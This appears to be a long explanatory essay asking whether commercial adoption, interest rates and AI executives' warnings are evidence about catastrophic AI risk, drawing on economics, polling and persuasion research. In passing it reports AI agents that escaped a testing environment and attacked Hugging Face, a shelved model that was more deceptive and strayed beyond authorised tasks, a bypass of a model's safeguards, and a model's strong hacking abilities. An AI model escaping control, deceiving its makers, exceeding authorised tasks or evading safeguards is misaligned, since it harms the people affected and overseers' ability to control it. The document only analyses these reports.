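| 100 | Bad | 99 | 57% | Buys |

If every trial from the third onwards goes badly, 98 firms have evidence against the tool but still buy it. An outsider sees only a hundred purchases. The first two firms both buy 59.5% of the time if the tool is worthwhile and 19.5% of the time if it is poor, so the outsider should put the chance that the tool is worthwhile at 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. The 98 later purchases don't change that estimate.

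With trials this accurate, about one in four poor tools would come to dominate the market. If a hundred firms published their trial results, they would almost never make the wrong choice. The problem can be worse when the first firm is better informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if its trial is even slightly more reliable than the others', every later firm copies it immediately, so a hundred purchases provide no more evidence than that first trial.

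Such agreement is fragile because so little information supports it. Even a public finding slightly less reliable than one firm's private trial is enough to make the next firm consider its own results again. Bikhchandani and colleagues applied this lesson to smoking: its health effects still needed investigating, even though millions of people smoked.

Real firms know more than the firms in the queue. They talk to each other, read reviews and stop paying for software that disappoints them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, concludes that learning from others can either pool information efficiently or block it completely. American business as a whole cannot be in a cascade of this kind, since only about a quarter of firms reported using AI in autumn 2026. Copying is more plausible within a single trade, where a few respected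 firms go first and the rest fear falling behind. The number of firms that tested a tool for themselves, and would have dropped it if it had failed, is therefore much better evidence than the number that use it.

### What everyday use tests

Even a hundred careful, independent trials would show only what the firms set out to test, which is whether the tool is worth its price. Firms learn whether it saves time, how often it makes mistakes and whether customers complain. These findings are evidence about present AI, and some of them concern safety. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in one out of a hundred conversations, its users would soon know.

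Wide adoption can reveal rare failures. A firm that uses a tool 10,000 times has only about a 1% chance of meeting a fault that occurs once in a million uses. A billion uses across the economy would produce about a thousand such faults, and somebody would probably notice the pattern. Years of wide use without a known serious fault are therefore some evidence that a tool is safe, provided that faults would be visible and somebody collects the reports.

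Most warnings of catastrophe concern risks that ordinary commercial use doesn't test. In September 2026, Amodei feared swarms of agents more capable than those then in use, and a clinic's good experience with dictation software isn't evidence of how such agents would behave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment inside OpenAI, so even a complete record of customer complaints would not have revealed them. A failure that ends in extinction also can't first appear in the statistics as a small number of cases.

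People who work with a technology every day can also misjudge what its next version will do. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later Fermi oversaw the first one. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before their first aeroplane flew. Both men were too pessimistic about the technology, though other experts have said "fifty years" and been right. But if Fermi couldn't judge the next three years of his field from the state of the laboratory, an office manager can't do so for AI from the state of a spreadsheet assistant.

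### Popular products that turned out to be harmful

Buyers tend to notice the qualities they were looking for before they notice others. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a village in New Mexico where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share of growers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. They had lost little and could go back to the old seed.

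The fault in asbestos took far longer to appear. In 1898, British factory inspectors described the harm that asbestos dust did to workers, and Britain introduced rules to control the dust in the early 1930s, but world production kept growing until the 1970s. Because the cancers that asbestos causes usually develop decades after exposure, a builder could use it happily for twenty years and learn a good deal about its fire resistance but hardly anything about its safety.

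Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year, and public health specialists warned against spreading lead through the streets. Drivers had good reason to like the fuel, because the lead stopped their engines knocking. Much of the harm fell on children who breathed the fumes, and drivers could not have detected it from the way their cars ran. The government began to phase lead out only in the 1970s. As with asbestos, some experts had warned of the danger before the product was in general use, and its later popularity was not evidence that they were wrong.

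Such cases are easy to find with hindsight, and they don't make it likely that AI is another. People have used many products for generations without any hidden disaster, and experts have raised alarms that proved excessive. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The following year, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions, which the American government turned into formal guidelines in 1976. The government relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as no outbreaks occurred and researchers tested whether the altered microbes could survive and spread.

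The biologists' fears had been too great, at least for most of the experiments, but scientists learned this by studying the hazard, not from commercial success. The American government had already loosened many of the rules by 1982, when it approved the first genetically engineered medicine, a form of insulin. The equivalent for AI would be experiments on whether models deceive their makers or escape control, and these can produce worrying results even when AI products are selling well.

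### The interest-rate argument

Investors have a stronger reason than ordinary users to think about the future, because they lose money if they get it wrong. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed that investors' beliefs about AI should be visible in real interest rates, the rates that lenders earn after inflation. They developed this idea in a paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

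People who expect AI to make them much richer will want to spend some of that wealth early, so they borrow more and save less. People who expect AI to kill them also have less reason to save. Either expectation should raise interest rates, because borrowers have to offer more interest to attract funds when people save less.

A simple version of the theory can be written as

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *δ* − *c*

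where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their spending, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *c* is an allowance for uncertainty, since people who are unsure of the future save more as a precaution. The number *γ* measures how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living to a changing one, and economists often set it at about 2. One extra percentage point of expected growth then raises the interest rate by two points, and one extra point of yearly extinction risk raises it by one. If all investors agreed with Hubinger that the chance of extinction within a decade was at least 10%, or roughly 1% a year, ten-year rates should be at least a point higher than they would otherwise be.

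Real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low in early 2023, and Chow and colleagues saw two possible reasons. Either markets were right that AI was unlikely to transform the world within that time, or they were badly underestimating how soon it would. A sceptic who trusts markets can cite the low rates as evidence against an early catastrophe, but they are equally evidence against an early boom. They would mean that AI is not very important yet, which doesn't make it safe.

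*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) summarises a revised version of the paper, which includes the effect of uncertainty and finds that countries with higher expected and actual growth tend to have higher medium-term real interest rates. This supports the part of the argument about a boom, but there is no comparable record for the part about extinction.

Interest rates have also risen. Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have gone up by about one percentage point since 2020. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add the same amount, but news about AI doesn't seem to have caused the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes over the three-day periods around releases of important AI models,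 and found that four estimates of the natural rate each fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points.

Andrews and Farboodi found the same tendency when they examined 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

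Under the simple theory, an average release lowered either the yearly growth investors expected by 0.049 points or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an economy so rich that nobody lacks anything, by 0.098 points. It would be strange if investors took faster progress in AI as a sign that both extremes were less likely, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. For example, AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds, or faster growth may make government debt less risky. They conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that bond yields can't show what investors expect it to do.

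Other economists dispute that a boom would raise interest rates. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the return on safe assets falls almost to zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result with a different model, in which households drive rates up by competing to build up wealth before AI arrives. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth mainly brought new goods, such as treatments that slow ageing, people might save more to afford them. Central bankers also disagree. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues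 that AI will hold down inflation and so leave room for lower rates.

The theory applies less well to extinction, because nobody can collect on a bet that it will happen. An investor who thinks the market underestimates the danger can bet that bond prices will fall, but will profit only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings. The investor could instead take out a large loan and spend it now, but would still owe the money if the world survived. Well-informed pessimists therefore have little incentive to keep trading until prices reflect what they know, whereas they would have one if they expected a poor harvest.

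Chow and colleagues' argument doesn't require any investor to profit from a bet, since interest rates would also rise if enough ordinary people stopped saving. But a quarter of American voters think AI is likely to cause extinction and still don't rank it among their top issues, so they are unlikely to have changed their retirement savings because of it.

Share prices are even less informative about extinction than interest rates. Suppose that in ten years a bond will pay 100 and a share in an AI company will pay 200, and that neither payment will be worth anything if humanity has died out. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the value of both by 10%, so the share is still worth twice as much as the bond. Andrews and Farboodi show that this holds for any two assets that pay out on the same date, because the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect if they survive. An AI company's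 shares can therefore rise sharply relative to bonds even if investors have formed no view on whether its product might cause human extinction.

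## The suspicion that warnings are marketing

Some critics believe that talk of extinction helps AI companies sell their products and shares. This view is attractive partly because it explains how executives can warn about AI while building it without contradicting themselves, since both activities would serve the same business. But its supporters disagree about what companies gain from frightening people, and evidence against one motive may not count against another.

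### Four ways a warning could pay

A warning about AI can advertise its power. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made this argument in the magazine Undark in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. "Doomsaying is great marketing," Calo wrote. People who think AI could end human existence will also think it has enormous potential, and any business, government agency or school that does without it will fear being left behind. Politicians may reason the same way and decide that China must not get ahead.

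Warnings might also attract investors. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, writes in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to raise money, on the reasoning that anything powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company present its own product as the safe one. Ng thinks people can become alarmist without planning to. Someone who enjoys the praise for a mild warning may make a stronger one, then feel bound to stay consistent.

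Another suspicion is that companies talk about future dangers to distract people from present ones. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, compares AI companies with cigarette makers in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives point to a far larger future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. Calo adds that this costs companies little. Repairing biased systems takes staff and money, whereas a company could claim to be reducing the risk of extinction by funding white papers and workshops and donating to sympathetic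 university labs.

Finally, companies may want rules that hurt their rivals. Much of the cost of complying with a regulation is the same for large and small firms. A licence that cost $20 million a year would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales but would bankrupt a start-up with $10 million. Altman suggested licences for AI developers at a White House meeting in 2023, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the smaller company Stability AI, called them "a kinda moat", according to an AI researcher writing in The Conversation that year. Ng also accuses companies that train large models of pushing governments to burden their competitors. Sacks has likewise accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

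Calo and Ng mainly argue that commercial interests help warnings about AI spread, which can be true even if everyone who gives one believes it. Their claim is narrower than people who quote them often suppose. Calo knows many of those who signed the 2023 statement and thinks most are genuinely concerned. Ng says any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

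### How many Americans share the suspicion

The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, beginning the day after Amodei's essay. According to The Express Tribune, about half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

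The 26% may understate the suspicion, because that answer covers only the advertising motive. Someone who thought Anthropic wanted rules that would cripple its rivals might have chosen neither answer, as about a quarter of the sample did. A respondent could also reasonably have wanted to choose both, since salespeople often believe in what they sell.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% of respondents said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity eventually, 20% called the risk significant, 26% called it moderate, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Altogether, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only about half thought the leaders were sincere, so at least 13% of the sample must have seen such a risk without calling the leaders sincere.

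Many people also seem to find AI leaders' warnings sincere without trusting the leaders in general. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in these leaders, while half of respondents to a Public First poll said the warnings were genuine. Together, these results imply that at least 24% of the public holds both opinions. The figure is approximate because the polls used different samples, but such people are probably about as common as those who call the warnings marketing.

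48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. Kamala Harris's 2024 voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump's by 44% to 40%. The phrase "good enough" may have increased support for a pause, because it implies that people would lose little. Respondents who wanted slower development, the most popular choice in Quinnipiac's poll, had to pick one of these answers or neither.

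### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The fear that AI might wipe out humanity is older than the companies that supposedly use it as advertising. In a blog post of February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk had compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were warning about it even earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares recall in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger models.

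These dates show that nobody invented the idea to sell chatbots. They are weaker evidence about what executives are doing now, since Altman could have been frightened in 2015 and found the fear useful in 2023. Even in 2015 he wasn't a detached observer, because he emailed Musk about starting an AI project three months after the blog post.

Altman's conduct in 2023 doesn't fit a simple plan to win favourable laws by scaring politicians, either. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when he listed areas of concern for Congress that May, he named privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy, but not extinction. Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Lawmakers would have been the best audience for an executive who wanted to exploit the fear of extinction.

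University researchers such as Bengio and Russell have no frontier company to promote. Giving warnings can still bring them attention, prestige and research grants, and Calo suspects that some university labs benefit in this way. But a professor can also win a large audience by calling the fears exaggerated, so these rewards don't obviously favour alarm. They are also tiny compared with a founder's stake in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

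Many of the richest people selling AI have played down fears about it, though one would expect most sellers to spread fear if fear sold AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers depend on, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". A supporter of the marketing explanation could reply that these companies have other things to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to believe in a technology that barely existed. That need could explain their early warnings better than those of 2026, when both had enormous revenues.

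People who sell AI don't seem to think that fear helps them sell it. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Amodei wrote in August that some people had also urged Anthropic to run a cheerful advertising campaign, in remarks reproduced by Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). He rejected the idea because promises that AI will cure cancer have become a cliché, and he thought that only curing it would win people over. Still, whether the warnings helped or hurt Anthropic's sales, they had not ruined them. Its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by April, more than OpenAI had last reported, though OpenAI disputed the accounting.

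### What the companies ask of governments

OpenAI has mostly fought regulation, whereas a company trying to capture its regulator should be asking for it. Casey Newton, the editor of Platformer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, lists several examples. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for frontier AI companies, and the governor vetoed it. It also lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act. More recently, it backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability when its models cause serious harm, provided it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

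SB 1047 is a good test because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have applied mainly to OpenAI and a few competitors of similar size, although Ng and others feared that it would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to modify. A company that wanted to burden small rivals might have opposed this bill because it largely spared them, but OpenAI did not propose a stricter one for start-ups, and it behaved like an ordinary company that wanted to avoid regulation.

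That record fits better with the idea that warnings distract from present harms. Kayser-Bril notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pressed for a weaker AI Act.

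But the order of events doesn't show that the warnings caused the change. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and European governments had their own reasons to protect their AI companies. The Act the European Union adopted in 2024 kept its rules on discrimination and other present harms and added duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. If the warnings were meant to spare frontier companies from regulation, they had limited success in Europe.

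Anthropic fits the charge of regulatory capture better. It says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. In summer 2026 it proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common system for scoring how badly someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, and hoped that this would become the basis of industry-wide rules (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). When some of the largest companies in a field draft its rules together, smaller ones are right to be suspicious. Yet a company that sincerely feared its competitors' carelessness would also want common rules. The details of the rules would reveal more about Anthropic's motives than its request for them, particularly whether a small developer could afford to comply and whether outsiders could change the rules.

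By 2026 the industry was also spending heavily to improve its image. The consumer group Public Citizen complains in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* that, after years of warning of catastrophe, major AI companies have turned to "massive lobbying spending" and sham coalitions to win people over. The companies would have had less need to reassure the public if frightening it had been good for business.

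### What caution and candour have cost

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. Dropping a finished model is expensive for a company in a close race, so the decision is better evidence of concern than any signature on a statement.

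The delay isn't evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction, though. Customers don't want a model that deceives them and does things they haven't asked for, so a company that cared only about profit might have held it back too. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face. And the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The warnings have become a legal risk. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*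 (2026). An executive who has publicly called a product potentially lethal will find it hard to tell a judge that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so company lawyers usually try to prevent such statements.

However, the suit came more than three years after most of these leaders signed the extinction statement. They may not have expected it in 2023, so it is poor evidence of what they were thinking then. Continuing to give equally blunt warnings would be more telling, now that opponents can use them in court. The plaintiffs' case depends on the danger being real, so they need the warnings to be more than sales talk.

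Spending on safety is harder to interpret than a cancelled launch, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more reliable, and a reputation for care helps to sell AI to banks and hospitals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and concentrated on distant catastrophes instead of everyday errors and misuse. Khlaaf was speaking after Anthropic amended a core safety principle amid growing competition. The principle had probably been constraining the company, since a company has no reason to drop an empty slogan that wins customers. Critics can still fairly say that the change shows how little the principle was worth.

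Anthropic also lost business by refusing to lift its limits on military and surveillance uses, because in February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. The company was evidently willing to lose revenue over some of its principles, though these did not concern human extinction.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can check whether a company is exaggerating when it warns about what its newest model can already do. Anthropic gave such a warning on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to the "large increase in capabilities". The model was exceptionally good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access through a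 programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising for it. Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing on a podcast, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, though OpenAI also kept its own GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public because of the danger. Sceptics could also point to GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November, and no disaster followed.

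In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and David Lie called Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back "evidence of seriousness", but objected that the company had published the model's successes without enough information to judge them. Mythos had turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. Contractors who checked 198 of its reports agreed with 89% of its severity ratings. But Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model reported flaws that did not exist, and a tool that raises thousands of false alarms still needs many experts to operate it. Schneier was blunter in an interview posted as Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, saying that many smaller models were just as capable.

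The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the researchers couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

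In June the research group Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two skills that both sides had tended to merge. An attacker needs both to find a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program, and to exploit it, which means working out how to use it to make the program do something its owner forbids.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some critics had called the two models about equal based on results from an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests so easy for both models that they couldn't show a difference.

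The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at more than three and a half times their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and the organisations might have found many of the same flaws by searching equally hard with older models. The security company Aisle showed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

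Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Anthropic had therefore been right about a large advance in exploiting flaws but may have overstated the advance in finding them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose organisation had helped raise the alarm, was undecided, putting himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (Wiblin).

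On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough. A sceptic will see the earlier restriction as build-up to a product launch. But a temporary restriction also makes sense if it was meant to give defenders a head start, and the safeguards were new.

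Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had just filed to go public, after investors valued it at $965 billion. Kahn quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". Officials told Anthropic they had acted because someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, so Girnus may have been wrong about the cause. Anthropic now played down the danger, describing the technique as narrow and saying it would also work on rival models. According to Bove, it had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Access returned after about two weeks.

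The episode suggests that a reputation for building dangerous products can both help and hurt a company preparing to sell shares. It also suggests that Anthropic, like any company, describes a danger differently when the government threatens to take its product away.

### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a warning with even less information for outsiders to check. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before making the announcement, but did not name the algorithms publicly and are keeping their methods secret.

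The subject was close to ideal for a company that wanted to make its unreleased models sound frighteningly powerful. But confirmation came almost at once, whereas the public had waited two months for a thorough review of the evidence on Mythos. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

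The companies also could have made the danger sound worse. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The British agency saw no immediate threat either. Both companies moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, as one would expect if they believed their findings. Because they made the announcement together, neither could use it to look more capable than the other.

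Both will still benefit if customers and investors conclude that their unreleased models are extraordinary, but this does not mean the finding is false.

### Sincere warnings and true warnings

In the cryptography case, the warning was correct even though the people who gave it had something to gain. Conversely, the biologists who asked their colleagues in 1974 to suspend gene-splicing experiments were sincere and were holding up work in their own field, but most of their fears turned out to be excessive. Even proof that AI executives are sincerely afraid would not show whether their fears are justified.

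Yudkowsky and Soares think arguments about executives' motives are mostly irrelevant. They write that whether discussing a danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger exists, and that anyone who wants to know about AI has to study AI. Ng, who considers their fears science fiction, also wants people to argue about substance instead of motives.

They are right about the danger itself, but most people can't assess the technical arguments and have to rely partly on what experts tell them. Motives therefore matter a good deal, because they affect how much a listener can learn from a warning. If an executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, the warning is no evidence either way.

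People who call the warnings marketing often conclude that AI is safe. That would follow only if executives were more likely to give warnings when there was no danger than when there was, perhaps to make a disappointing product seem impressive. A start-up with little to show investors might do this. It is much less plausible for companies whose models have broken into other firms' computers and found flaws in the internet's cryptography.

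## How people judge a speaker who has something to gain

Listeners can't see a speaker's motives, so they guess at them from the speaker's job, past conduct and audience. Those guesses affect the speaker's source credibility, meaning how competent and trustworthy the audience thinks the speaker is. Hovland and Weiss (1951) measured the effect of source credibility by giving Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students read an article on the prospects for atomic submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's position when it was attributed to a trustworthy source, compared with about 7% when it was attributed to an untrustworthy one.

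Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students no longer connected what they had read with its source. Later researchers found this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions, such as when people learn the source after the message. Someone who reads an alarming claim about AI and only then notices that an AI executive made it might dismiss it at first and half believe it a month later. Headlines usually name the executive, though, which makes the effect less likely.

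### Two kinds of bias

In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two biases that listeners may suspect in a speaker. They may suspect that the speaker's background has distorted their view of the facts, which is called knowledge bias, or that the speaker is unwilling to say what they know, often because of who is listening, which is called reporting bias.

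In *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), participants read about a small town in the American West whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech taking the environmental side. Some participants learned that the lawyer had past ties to environmental interests, and others learned of past ties to industry. In some versions the lawyer spoke to company workers, and in others to a group of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

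The speech was less persuasive when participants had expected the candidate to take the pro-environment side. They thought a candidate with an environmental background was sincere, but that the background had biased the candidate's view of the facts. They thought a candidate who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere. When the candidate said the same thing to company workers, or had a pro-industry background, neither bias could explain the speech, so participants tended to conclude that the facts supported it.

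Both suspicions arise with AI. An executive with shares to sell may say whatever helps the share price, which would be a reporting bias. A researcher who has worked for years among people who fear AI may be sincere but have heard mostly one side. The Annenberg panel rated AI scientists' competence well above their trustworthiness, which hints that Americans worry more about reporting bias, though the survey didn't measure concern about either bias directly.

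The participants in the river experiment started out neutral, but many people who hear about AI already have an opinion. Wood suspected that the pattern would not hold when a speaker's position was far from the listener's own. The listener might refuse to believe that facts could lead anyone to such a view, and call the speaker biased whatever interests were involved. If Wood was right, a person who finds the idea of extinction absurd won't be impressed even by a warning from an executive with a lot to lose. Wood also noted that earlier experiments had not always found the expected effect. In one from 1968, a speaker who said what the audience expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as a speaker the audience knew nothing about.

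Listeners can also correct for a speaker's bias instead of ignoring the speaker. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value used cars using estimates from sources who had examined them. The sources differed in how much they knew about cars, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. A buyer can adjust the estimate from a seller's friend downward and still learn something from it, especially if the friend is a mechanic. But the buyer has to know which way the friend is biased, and people disagree about which way an AI company is biased when it issues a warning.

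### Which way an AI company's interest points

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested how people judge a speaker with an obvious personal interest in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read a newspaper interview with "Joe the Shoulder", a convicted criminal who argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. When he argued for leniency, he failed to persuade readers, who moved slightly toward the opposite view. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as a respected public official who made the same case.

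An AI executive who warns of catastrophe may resemble the criminal in either role. Suppose two listeners initially think that an executive is 50% likely to be sincere, and that half of sincere executives would give a public warning. The first listener thinks warnings scare off customers and invite regulation, so only 10% of insincere executives would give one. The second thinks warnings make the product sound powerful, so 80% of insincere executives would. After hearing the same warning, the first listener should put the chance of sincerity at 83% and the second at 38%. Neither has reasoned badly, and more warnings of the same kind could widen their disagreement. Both kinds of listener seem common, since about half of Americans said in a Politico poll that the leaders' warnings were sincere and a quarter called them promotion.

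There is some evidence for each assumption. *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Amodei had to answer critics who said his talk of mass job losses and concentrated power had fed the backlash against AI. A backlash can be expensive. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count of at least 75 data-centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. But much of that opposition was about electricity bills, and nobody knows how much the warnings added to it. Semafor also reported that Anthropic's revenue had grown 14-fold in the second quarter. The warnings hadn't stopped customers from buying, though that doesn't mean they helped.

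Amodei's call to slow down is equally hard to interpret. He argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two", as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). A general slowdown would delay revenue for a company near the front of the race, but it might also preserve its lead. The next day, in an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. Accusing his own industry appears to go against his interest, but it also makes Anthropic look like the honest exception.

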